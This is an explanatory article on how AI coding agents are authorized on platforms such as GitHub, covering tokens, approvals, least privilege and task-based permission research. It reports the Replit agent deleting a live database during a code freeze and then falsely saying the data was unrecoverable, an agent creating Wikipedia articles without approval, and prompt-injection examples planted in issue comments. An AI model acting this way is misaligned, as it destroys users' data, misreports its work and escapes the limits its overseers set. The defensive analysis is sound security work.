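# Authorizing AI agents on collaboration platforms: permission for a task or approval of each action

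## What an agent can do on a shared platform, and who lets it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a website's programming interface. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems in which a language model works with ordinary software to run external tools. The model produces only text, including tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this command" or "post this comment". The software around the model carries out each request and passes the result back, and the model then produces its next call. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent work this way.

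Many of these calls now go to collaboration platforms, which are shared services, such as issue trackers, wikis and the software host GitHub, where many people work and can see each other's changes. An agent needs a credential to act there, meaning a token or key that the platform accepts as proof that it may perform an operation. While an agent that edits a file on a laptop affects the laptop's owner, one with a GitHub credential can change code that colleagues depend on or write to strangers under its user's name. An organization that uses such agents has to decide which actions a person permits in advance and which a person decides on one at a time.

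### Repositories, branches and pull requests

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Anyone can read a public repository, even without a GitHub account, but only the owner and the collaborators the owner has chosen can see a private one. People work on branches, which GitHub's glossary defines as parallel versions of the repository where someone can work without disturbing the main version. Pushing means sending changes from one's own computer to the copy on GitHub, where others can fetch them.

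A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it enters the main branch. Reviewers comment on it, approve it or ask for further changes, and a merge then applies the changes to the branch. A user can revert a merge on GitHub, which opens a new pull request that undoes the changes. Administrators can protect a branch so that nobody can merge into it until the required reviews and checks are complete.

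In many repositories, pushing files may also start automated workflows, which are programs that GitHub runs when a given event occurs. The most common kind builds the software and runs its tests after each change, a practice called continuous integration. Other workflows publish a new version or install it on the servers that customers use.

People discuss the project in pull requests and in issues, which are threads about bugs and suggestions. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. An outsider who wants to change the code can make a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and open a pull request from there. People who watch a repository or have taken part in a thread get notifications on the site or by email.

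### The failing date test

Suppose a developer at a small company asks an agent to fix a failing test in the company's private repository. The test checks that the program computes an invoice's due date correctly, and the agent traces the failure to a bug in a public library that the program uses for date arithmetic. To serve the request, the agent could edit the company's files to work around the bug, run the tests, install another version of the library, push a branch, open a pull request and merge it. It could also serve the request by commenting on the library's public issue page and proposing a fix there.

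| Step | What remains after an attempt to undo it | Who sees the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files on the developer's computer | Nothing, if the developer had saved the earlier version in Git | The developer |
| Run the tests | Usually nothing | The developer |
| Install a package | Effects of any code that ran during installation | The developer |
| Push a new branch | Copies that colleagues have fetched, and the effects of any workflow that the push started | Collaborators on the private repository |
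| Open a pull request | A closed thread and the notifications | Collaborators, especially those whose review it requests |
| Merge the pull request | Both the change and its reversal in the history, and the effects of any release in between | Collaborators, and customers if a workflow releases the main version |
| Comment on the library's issue page | Emails to people who follow the thread | Anyone, including people without an account |
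| Propose a fix to the library | A closed public thread, and the time that maintainers spent on it | Anyone, and above all the library's maintainers |

Who an action affects does not determine how easily it can be undone. A merge changes software that the whole company relies on, but GitHub provides a standard way to revert it. A comment changes no code, but its author cannot recall any email notifications it has triggered, and if it quotes the failing lines, it publishes part of a private repository. The comment and the proposed fix are external actions because they affect people outside the team that set the task.

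Anthropic has had to decide which actions on much the same list to allow in Claude Code. In the product's auto mode, a second model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic, the agent may by default edit files in its working folder, install packages that the project already declares, push a branch, and open a pull request that matches the user's request. The second model blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and from opening one against a different repository unless the user named that repository. It also blocks comments that would put internal details, such as file paths or code names, on a public page without the user's permission.

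The default rules do not divide actions strictly by their effects. They allow a push straight to the main branch of the working repository, which can change the main version just as an unreviewed merge does. The second model still checks the contents of such a push, and the repository's branch protection or a user's rule against pushing can also stop it.

### Three things called permission

People use "permission" to mean what a credential makes possible, what a person has authorized, or what a person approves at the moment of action. The date test shows how these can differ.

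A credential sets the technical limit on what an agent can do. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes a token as having the powers of the person who created it, except any that person left out. GitHub calls some bundles of powers "scopes", but the scope of an authorization is broader. It covers the resources an agent may touch, the kinds of effect it may have, where it may send things and the period in which it may act.

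The developer can choose between two types of personal token. A fine-grained token can be limited to selected repositories and particular operations. GitHub warns that a classic token gives access to all the repositories in the organizations its owner can access, as well as the owner's personal repositories. However, only a classic token can write to public repositories to which its owner has no tie. A developer who wants the agent to propose a fix to the date library using a personal token therefore has to give it a classic one, even though that type is harder to restrict.

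GitHub also offers ready-made token settings for common purposes, including one labeled "Update code and open a pull request". A token with these settings can write to the repository's contents and workflow files, and GitHub's description mentions pushing to main. A developer who picks these settings and asks for a pull request has authorized the agent to propose a change. But unless the main branch is protected, the token would also let the agent add the change to the main version without review. Doing so would be overreach, an action that serves the task, or seems to, but goes beyond what the person authorized.

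An agent may also be authorized to do something it is technically unable to do. A developer who is entitled to decide on a merge may tell Copilot cloud agent to merge its own fix, but GitHub built the agent so that it cannot approve or merge pull requests.

Approving an action at the moment it happens is different from authorizing it. In its manual mode, Claude Code stops before most commands and shows the user what it is about to run. In Anthropic's example, the prompt displays the command "npm test" with the description "Run the test suite" and asks whether to proceed. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "test". If the script also uploads a report to an outside service, a developer who answers yes has approved the command but may never have meant to authorize the upload. An action can also be authorized without being individually approved, as when the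 developer asks for a pull request and auto mode lets the agent open it without a prompt.

If the developer adds "leave the main branch alone" to the request, the authorization becomes narrower, but the token's permissions stay the same. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces its permission rules, while instructions to the model affect what it attempts. A limit that exists only in the request depends on the agent, or whatever checks the agent's actions, interpreting it correctly.

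### Between authorizing a task and approving an action

Task authorization is permission that a person gives an agent once, in advance, to do what a stated task requires within stated limits. It normally comes from the agent's sponsor, the identified person who set the agent to work and is responsible for what it does. Action approval is a person's decision to allow or refuse a single action just before the agent would take it.

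Neither permission for a task nor approval of each action works well alone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that no user can specify every permission before the work begins, because new sub-goals appear along the way. The developer with the failing test did not know that a public library was at fault, and so could not have said in advance whether the agent was allowed to write to its maintainers. Approval of each action avoids this difficulty but constantly interrupts the user. The same paper says that a request to reorganize a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, and that approval fatigue, the decline in attention as prompts accumulate, is a common complaint. Agent makers have therefore built several forms of authorization between the two.

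Plan approval comes after the agent has studied the problem and before it changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a proposal. In ordinary use it cannot edit the source code until the user accepts the proposal. The user also chooses at that point whether to review each later edit or leave the checking to the second model. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished pull request. In the date test, the developer would learn from a plan that the agent had found a fault in someone else's library, and could decide whether to allow the public comment before the agent wrote it.

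Approval for a session covers all actions of one kind until the current stretch of work ends. When a user asks Claude Code not to show the prompt for modifying files again, that permission lasts for the session. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot also offers session-wide permissions, which Wang and colleagues describe as combining many decisions into one grant at the start.

The prompt for "npm test" offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. If the developer selects it, Claude Code saves a standing rule that applies in later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Users can also write rules by hand to allow an action, refuse it, or require a prompt each time. When several rules match, refusing takes precedence over asking, and asking over allowing, so a narrow exception cannot override a broad ban.

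These forms can't be ranked simply from loose to strict, because they differ in both how much they cover and how long they last. A rule that allows "npm test" covers far less than an authorization to fix the date test, but it will still apply next month, when the agent is working on something else and the test script may have changed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research on how a permission granted at one time may not suit a later context. Wang and colleagues add that in most products users can easily widen such grants during a session and rarely narrow them again.

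### How common the controls are

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen (76%) had settings that limit scope, such as which folders, networks or tools the agent can reach. Fifteen (71%) had approval of actions while the agent runs, and 14 (67%) had written policies, meaning rules or instructions a person writes for the agent. Products often combine them, and Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each had all three.

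The researchers worked from official documentation, company engineering blogs, safety reports and public accounts of incidents. Two of them independently classified a random fifth of the material, and one classified the rest while the other spot-checked it. Their counts therefore show which controls companies describe publicly, but not how many users turn them on.

The count of 14 systems with written policies may be too high. The itemized table behind it has 14 entries for deployed products, but three are separate features of Claude Code and two belong to the code editor Cursor, which leaves eleven distinct products. In five of the 14 cases, by the researchers' count, the policy is text that the model reads and is supposed to follow, with no separate software to enforce it.

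Michael and Roesner looked at fewer products but tested them, trying five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. Four of the five relied on asking the user frequent questions at least some of the time. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the researchers had to approve every action covered by a permission setting and found no way to grant approval in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser.

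The April survey by Wang and colleagues found no deployed system that used what they call intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request without asking the user. That finding no longer describes the field. Claude Code's auto mode comes very close to intent anchoring, since Anthropic says the second model blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In recent versions, auto mode is also the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so developers who want to answer the prompts themselves now generally have to select manual mode.

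## Limits built into the platform

An agent can misread its instructions, and a second model can misjudge the agent's actions. Some limits do not depend on any model's judgment, and the reasoning behind them is much older than language models. If the agent's credential does not cover an operation, the platform blocks it, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

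Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), proposed eight design principles for controlling access to shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even to a program that nobody suspects of malice. It also makes misuse of a privilege quicker to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege.

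To fix the failing date test, an agent has to read one repository, push to one new branch and open a pull request. The developer's own token, especially a classic one, is likely to allow far more, because the developer also uses it for other work. An agent on the developer's computer may find other credentials there. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how an agent with command-line tools can search configuration files, logs and SSH keys, which people use to log in to servers.

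A program with too much authority can also let users do things they have no permission to do. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

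Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the license, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because some people had good reasons to send output to that directory and the staff would have had to update the check whenever they added a sensitive file. Tymshare tried a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

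Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to change the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

An agent with a developer's token resembles the compiler. Its authority comes from the developer, but the text it reads may come from anyone. Suppose a stranger posts a comment in the date library's issue thread telling agents to paste their configuration files into a reply. The agent can read the company's private files, which the stranger cannot. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection. GitHub warns that a misled agent could upload secrets to the web or hide them in public issues, pull requests and comments.

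Least privilege reduces what an agent can do if it follows a planted instruction, because the agent cannot, for example, leak secrets it does not hold. It does not stop the agent from following the instruction.

### GitHub's cloud agent

GitHub runs Copilot cloud agent in a temporary environment that it destroys after each session. Only people with write access to a repository can assign the agent work there, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes text that a model could read but people viewing the page cannot see, such as HTML comments. This filter does not remove visible instructions, so a developer still has to read an outsider's issue before assigning it to the agent.

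Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* states that the agent can access only the repository where it is working. GitHub explains that the agent can push to only one branch there. If someone mentions the agent in an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, GitHub creates a new branch with a name that begins "copilot/". The agent cannot run Git commands directly, and any protections on the repository's branches apply to it as well.

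Before the agent finishes, GitHub's tools check the new code for security flaws, exposed keys and dependencies with known vulnerabilities. The agent tries to fix any problems they find. Repository administrators can turn these checks off, so the checks are less firm than the limit on branches.

A person must then act, because the agent cannot mark its draft pull request as ready for review or merge it. If the repository requires approvals, one from the person who requested the work does not count toward the required number. Microsoft also describes an earlier step where the user decides whether to create a pull request at all.

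In the date test, the cloud agent could work around the bug and push its fix for review. It could not change the company's other repositories. It also could not propose a repair to the public library, even if the developer wanted it to, because that library is in another repository. The developer would have to propose the repair personally or use a different agent with a broader credential.

GitHub applies the same protections to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex when they work through its service, a feature still in public preview. Because the service provides these protections, a developer who runs Claude Code on a laptop with a personal token does not get them.

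An automation can start the cloud agent without a person's request, either on a schedule or in response to an event in the repository, such as a new issue. By default, GitHub ignores events caused by people without write access. The automation's creator also chooses which tools the agent may use, which limits the harm an outsider's text can do if it reaches the agent.

A firewall limits where the agent can send data. It follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, refusing access by default and listing the exceptions. GitHub always lets the agent reach the addresses it needs to work with GitHub, and a recommended list adds common sources of software packages. The agent could therefore install another version of the date library, but a request to an unlisted website would fail. GitHub would then add a warning to the pull request, giving the blocked address and the command that made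 the request.

In April 2026, GitHub gave organization administrators central control over the firewall for Copilot cloud agent (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). They can turn the firewall on or off for every repository in an organization, add addresses to a shared list and stop individual repositories from adding their own. By default, these settings are still managed separately for each repository.

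The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover the setup steps that a repository's owners configure, or servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall and that nobody should treat it as a complete security solution. The firewall does not meet Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access.

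### Workflows that wait for a person

An agent that can write to only one branch can still write code that later runs with broader permissions than the agent has. Suppose the company's test workflow has access to a key for publishing new releases. If the workflow runs the test script from the agent's branch, any code the agent put in that script also has access to the key.

For this reason, GitHub does not run workflows on the agent's changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises people to inspect the changes before they click, especially changes to the files that define the workflows. The click is a form of action approval, but it allows a body of code to run, so it protects the repository only if the person has read that code.

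In March 2026, GitHub began letting repository administrators skip this approval step. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, which uses the agent's earlier name, says that GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open source project because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. It also says that waiting for a person delays the test results, and that some teams may accept the risk to work faster.

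GitHub still requires the click by default, though a repository administrator can turn the requirement off. GitHub warns in its current documentation that doing so "may allow unreviewed code written by Copilot to gain write access to your repository". Such code might also gain access to the secrets that workflows use.

The risk of skipping the approval click depends on what the workflows can do. The risk is small if they only run tests, hold no secrets and have a read-only token. But the setting applies to a whole repository, so a powerful release workflow may start along with a harmless test. Microsoft notes that repository and organization settings can control which workflows may run and what their built-in token permits. An administrator can tighten those settings before removing the click.

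### Agents without write access

GitHub Agentic Workflows separates the agent from the credentials that grant write access. The system runs agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, where all the programs in a job can normally access the same secrets. GitHub designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it should not.

The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own restricted network. It can read the repository but cannot write to it. The key for calling its language model stays outside the container, in a separate program that forwards the calls. GitHub acknowledges a tradeoff between isolation and usefulness, because coding requires compilers and many other tools. As a compromise, it lets the agent read but not change the host machine's files, and shows empty folders in place of selected ones.

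When the agent's work calls for a comment or a pull request, it records a request. After the agent has stopped, other programs discard requests that the configuration does not allow, moderate the text and remove secrets. A separate job with write permission then carries out whatever remains. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference for this mechanism, lists the limits that a workflow's author can set. An author who wants an agent to ask for missing details in bug reports might write:

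```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
    target: "triggering"
    required-labels: [needs-info]
    max-links: 5
```

The first three lines let the agent read the code and the issues. The rest lets it request one comment on the issue that started the workflow, if that issue has the label "needs-info". The comment may contain at most five links, instead of the default 50.

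The "target" line addresses part of Hardy's problem. When it is set to "triggering", the event that started the workflow determines where the comment goes, so planted text cannot redirect it to another issue. If the author uses an asterisk instead, the agent can name any issue, much as the Tymshare user could name any file. Even then, the agent may edit an existing comment only if the author has listed it, and GitHub tells authors to build that list from trusted data instead of the agent's output.

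Safe outputs do not guarantee human review. An author can configure them to merge a pull request once it meets set conditions, although GitHub labels that option experimental. Another option approves a workflow run that is waiting for release, which automates a decision meant for a person. Even without a safe-outputs section, the agent can have one issue created per run unless the author turns that off.

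### Personal tokens and app tokens

The job that writes still needs a credential, commonly a fine-grained personal token or a token from a GitHub App, an integration that an organization installs on the repositories it chooses. Both tokens can limit an agent to particular repositories and operations, but they differ in how long they last and in whose name the agent acts.

A fine-grained token belongs to a person and works until it expires or someone revokes it, which may be months later. An app requests a new token when it needs one, and that token expires after an hour, so a thief has less time to use it if an agent leaks it. This advantage disappears if the agent can read the app's private key, because anyone with the key can request more tokens.

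Actions taken with a developer's personal token appear under the developer's name, while an app has its own identity. When an organization enables Claude or Codex on GitHub, for example, GitHub installs an app for that agent and records the app's actions in the organization's audit log. Saltzer and Schroeder call an entity that receives authorizations a "principal" and describe it as the unit of accountability. An agent using a developer's token is the same principal as the developer, so the platform's records may not show which of them acted.

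Personal tokens are easier to set up, since a developer can create one without installing anything. According to GitHub's own instructions, an agentic workflow that has to read other repositories needs a personal token with access to them. For a long-running agent that many people use, an app is usually the better choice, because its access does not depend on one employee's account and a leaked token soon expires.

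Repository permissions also do not cover everything a workflow can reach. The "id-token: write" setting gives a workflow no power to change the repository, but according to GitHub, it lets the workflow request a short-lived token for signing in to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. The provider's settings determine what the workflow can do there. Someone who checked only the repository permissions could mistake such a workflow for a harmless, read-only one even if it can change a live service.

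### The Replit database deletion

An agent can break a limit that exists only as an instruction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

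Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live service. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is much weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behavior that does not describe the real cause. The agent had also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later restored it.

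Lemkin had withdrawn the agent's authorization to make changes and, according to SaaStr, had given it eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent still had a credential that allowed changes. It had direct access to the production database while it was developing the app, and Lemkin's team had not realized that the preview and development versions used the same database. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin's complaint that users of such products had no way to enforce a freeze.

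Least privilege would have prevented this loss. If the agent's credential had given it access only to a test database, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that Replit had begun separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database and the published app to a production one. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code.

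GitHub's limit on branches would not have prevented the deletion, which did not pass through a repository. An agent that follows every branch rule can still hold a database password. A firewall might have blocked the connection to the database, but GitHub's firewall would not cover an agent that connected through an MCP server.

Separate databases do not remove the risk entirely. The agent writes code for the published app, which connects to the production database, so a faulty delete command can still reach live data once the user publishes it. The held workflows on GitHub guard against the same kind of danger, in which code from an agent with few permissions later runs with more. In both cases, someone has to check the code before it runs with that greater access.

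### Wanted and unwanted comments

Deleting a production database is almost never part of a development task, so a platform can block it in advance. Comments are harder to control, because posting one can be what the sponsor wanted or something the sponsor would never have allowed.

Suppose the company uses the configuration above, and a customer reports that an invoice shows the wrong due date. The agent might ask for the customer's time zone to help find the bug, or it might promise a fix by Friday, although nobody at the company has agreed to one. A token with permission to comment allows both comments, and either would be the only one in that run, on the right issue, with no links or secrets.

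GitHub's filters can catch some bad comments by their form. GitHub rejects a comment that consists only of the word "test", for instance, but accepts "Test coverage improved" without checking whether it is true. Similarly, a filter that removes passwords may let through a description of an unannounced product, because the description does not look like a password.

Limits on quantity help prevent spam. GitHub gives the example of an agent that holds no secrets but overwhelms a project's maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests. However, an agent limited to one comment per run can still leave a useless comment on every new issue if the workflow runs for each one.

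The capabilities Hardy proposed would not solve this either. A capability for the right output file would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would not have shown whether the user wanted the text the compiler wrote to that file. A token restricted to a single issue has the same limitation. It does not record what the sponsor asked the agent to do or what the people in the thread expect, and whether a comment belongs there depends on both.

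## Authorizing a task

Unlike a token, a task authorization records what the sponsor wants done. It has six elements: the person who grants it, the goal, the resources the agent may use, the effects it may have, the destinations it may send things to, and the time the permission ends. The last four make up its scope. An action is authorized if it serves the goal and stays within the scope, and if the grantor had the power to permit it.

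For the failing date test, the developer might write:

> Find and fix the cause of the failing due-date test in the invoice repository. You may edit files in that repository, run its tests, install any published version of the date library, push one new branch and open one pull request. You may read the library's public pages but not post there. Send nothing from the repository anywhere else. This permission ends when someone merges or closes the pull request, or on Friday at 18:00, whichever comes first.

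| Step | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Edit files on the developer's computer | Yes, within the invoice repository |
| Run the tests | Yes |
| Install a package | Only a published version of the date library |
| Push a new branch | Yes, one |
| Open a pull request | Yes, one |
| Merge the pull request | No |
| Comment on the library's issue page | No, although the agent may read the page |
| Propose a fix to the library | No |

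The goal rules out some actions that the scope would allow. For example, the agent could make the test pass by editing a permitted file to change the due date the test expects, but customers would still get invoices with the wrong date. The grantor matters because people cannot delegate permissions they don't have. If only a release manager may merge changes at this company, the developer cannot authorize an agent to merge them.

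Products do not always let users revoke a permission. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access they had granted to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but when they reopened an old session from the app's history, it still had access.

### Implied permission

Few people write instructions this detailed. A developer is more likely to type "fix this bug" and leave the agent to work out what it is allowed to do.

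The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with the same problem. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law, calls the permission one person gives another to act for them "actual authority". It covers acts that the instructions state or imply, and acts necessary or incidental to achieving the objectives behind them. Its scope depends on what the person acting reasonably understands the other to want, given the context, when deciding what to do. The rule was written for people, but it can serve as a standard for interpreting a request to a software agent.

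Reading the code, editing it and running the tests are necessary to carry out the instruction "fix this bug". Opening a pull request is incidental to the task if the team delivers every change that way, but a developer who works alone may expect only edited files.

A public comment to the date library's maintainers is neither necessary nor incidental if the company can work around the bug. If only the maintainers can fix it, the comment is arguably necessary, but the agent still has to consider what the developer would want. The company keeps its code private, which is some reason to think it doesn't want an agent to discuss that code in public, so the agent should ask the developer before commenting.

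A developer who tells an agent to "get this merged" is asking for an outcome that depends on other people. The request covers incidental steps: updating the branch, answering reviewers' questions and asking a colleague for a review. If the reviews are complete and the developer is entitled to merge, it also covers the merge itself. The agent could also get the change merged by deleting a failing test or switching off the branch protection, but the request does not imply permission for either, because the team uses the tests and the protection to decide whether the change should be merged.

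This standard works less well when the agent lacks the context that a colleague would have. Wang and colleagues give "fix this bug" as an example of a request too vague for any later check to settle borderline cases. They also describe explicit requests that permit more than the user intended, such as telling an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which lets whoever wrote the file decide what the agent does. Asking the user can supply some of the missing context. In an experiment they cite, agents that could ask for clarification had up to 74% more success on underspecified tasks than agents that could not.

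### Task-based authorization controls

Security researchers tried to attach permissions to tasks long before language models could carry out tasks. In *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) began with the example of a signature on a paper form. A signature allows certain activities for a limited time, and the person who signs usually takes responsibility for them. But computer permissions often took effect too early and remained long after the work was over.

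In conventional access control, a permission combines a subject, an object and an action. Thomas and Sandhu added two more components:

- Conventional: P ⊆ S × O × A
- Task-based: P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

P is the set of permissions, S the subjects, O the objects and A the actions. U holds counts that limit how often and how long a permission can be used, and AS identifies the "authorization-step", the equivalent of a single signature. A conventional permission would let the agent open pull requests in the invoice repository, while a task-based one would let it open only one, under the developer's instruction to fix the date test. The system would then switch the permission off.

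An authorization-step is dormant until a task invokes it, and then becomes valid or invalid. The system can also put a valid step on hold, which suspends its permissions without canceling them. Each step records which member of an eligible group granted it. For example, if any sales clerk may sign orders, the step for order 1208 records which clerk signed it.

Steps can depend on one another. For example, a company could require one person to authorize the review of a change before a different person authorizes merging it. Several steps can also form a composite authorization. Thomas and Sandhu's example is a bank transfer, which needs one authorization to withdraw money and another to deposit it. Each composite authorization has a critical set of steps, and the whole authorization becomes invalid if any of those steps does.

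Thomas and Sandhu presented a conceptual model and were still building a prototype. They had in mind workflows such as order processing, where an organization knows the steps beforehand. An agent that traces a bug to someone else's library has reached a step that nobody listed beforehand.

### Wikipedia's bot approvals

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task in which a bot edits pages, uploads files or takes other logged actions. The policy's stated reasons are that bots can edit much faster than people, that each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and that a faulty bot can cause severe disruption.

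The operator first files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that other editors want it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a body of technically experienced editors approved by the community, then usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and fixes any mistakes. If problems arise, the group can extend the trial. Once the group approves the task, an editor who can assign account rights marks the account as a bot. The group can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks, especially if it trusts the operator.

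The operator may later make small changes that fit a reasonable interpretation of the original approval. If a bot is approved to archive discussions on one project's page, the operator can change how old a thread must be before the bot archives it. To archive another project's page, the operator should probably file another request, though the group might approve it quickly. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs new approval to remove deleted files as well. Both expansions would apply much the same technique to material that the community had not considered.

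Some tasks are generally unsuitable for approval. The policy bars unsupervised bots from correcting spelling in most cases, because whether a word is wrong depends on its context and the operator cannot foresee every exception. Many tasks people give to AI agents also depend on context.

An approved task can be broad. In its 2024 rules, Wikimedia Commons, the media library that Wikipedia and related projects share, accepted task descriptions as general as "uploading images" but required a new request for any significant new task.

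In March 2026, Wikipedia blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for creating articles without approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Gizmodo, citing the agent's blog, reports that the agent's operator told it to edit Wikipedia but that it chose the articles itself. A blog written by a language model is weak evidence of what the operator said. If the account is right, the operator gave the agent a goal with almost no defined scope, and also could not authorize it alone, because only Wikipedia's community can approve bots.

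### From a written task to enforceable limits

People enforce Wikipedia's approvals by watching what bots do and blocking accounts that go beyond what was approved. Researchers are trying to have software enforce the limits of a task before an agent acts. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for permission systems that individual users can control and divided the work into specifying, deriving and enforcing a policy.

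Specifying is how the user expresses the policy, for instance as a sentence, a choice among fixed options or a structured rule. Deriving turns this into the policy that the system applies internally. Enforcing detects violations while the agent runs. In the date test, the developer specifies "open one pull request", a program derives a rule with a limit of one, and another program stops the second attempt.

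Mistakes can occur at any of these points. In five of the 21 proposals, the user doesn't provide an explicit policy, and a model predicts one from the request or other context. This is less work for the user, but they may never see which permissions the model inferred.

Michael and Roesner found that 12 proposals reduced the effort of writing policies, 11 gave policies a formal structure, and 12 enforced them deterministically, either with ordinary software or by asking the user. None fully achieved all three, and none included a proof that its enforcement program was correct. Such a proof matters because a precise policy gives little protection if the program that applies it has a bug.

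*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive the limits directly from the task. It criticizes OAuth, a common standard for letting one service act in a person's account on another. An OAuth permission typically covers a kind of operation, such as making transfers, without recording that the user asked for one transfer of $100 to Bob.

In the PAuth system, the user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to every service involved. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account. Chase's own language model translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software uses that program to work out which transfer Chase should expect. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns it with a digital signature, so the agent cannot alter the figure. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi.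 If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 simulated calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. All 100 tasks ran without a question to the user when they were fully specified, compared with 71 in their original wording. The other 29 left something out or referred to information stored elsewhere. One was to update a rent payment, but the new amount was missing.

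PAuth caught all 634 departures. The researchers describe these calls as "blocked", meaning that the system asked the user about each one, so the result does not show that people would have refused them. The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks were favorable, since most were unambiguous and the necessary tools were available.

The method suits payments better than programming. A bank can calculate a quarter of a balance, but a service cannot calculate from "fix this bug" which lines of code the agent should write. PAuth treats model-generated text as unpredictable, and an unpredictable value never counts as a match. If PAuth in its present form governed the date test, it would have to request approval for the agent's patch. A system for coding agents would need to limit where the patch may go and leave its content to tests and reviewers.

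### One request, four sets of permissions

Sharma and colleagues derive the limits from the task. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, instead supplied correct limits and measured what they prevent. Permission systems are hard to compare because a language model may make a different request each time it runs. An agent might try to delete a file under one system and only read it under another, so a difference in harm could come from chance. Hagverdiyev's method, paired replay, avoids this by recording one request from the model and submitting it under each system.

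The main experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each, the model received a task and retrieved content containing a planted malicious instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request, then submitted it under four conditions, resetting the simulated service each time. The first used a valid but broad token with no limits on actions or resources. The second used a token limited to the actions and resources the task needed. The third added proof that the sender was the token's rightful holder, and the fourth had a separate policy program check the same limits.

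Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, produced 6,374 valid requests after reading the planted instructions. Of these, 2,054 went beyond the task. The broad token let 1,649 of them succeed, and the rest failed for other reasons. The share of valid requests that did harm under the broad token ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. No request did harm under the three limited conditions, none of which blocked a request that the task permitted.

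A correctly enforced limit should produce zero, as Hagverdiyev points out. The 2,054 requests that went beyond the task are more informative, and the limits did not reduce them. The experiment did not measure whether the agents finished their tasks correctly, and it used models much smaller than the leading ones.

A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for agent security. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with limited permissions. But the agent completed its task in only five of the broad-permission runs and six of the limited-permission runs, so the test provides little evidence about whether limits hinder useful work.

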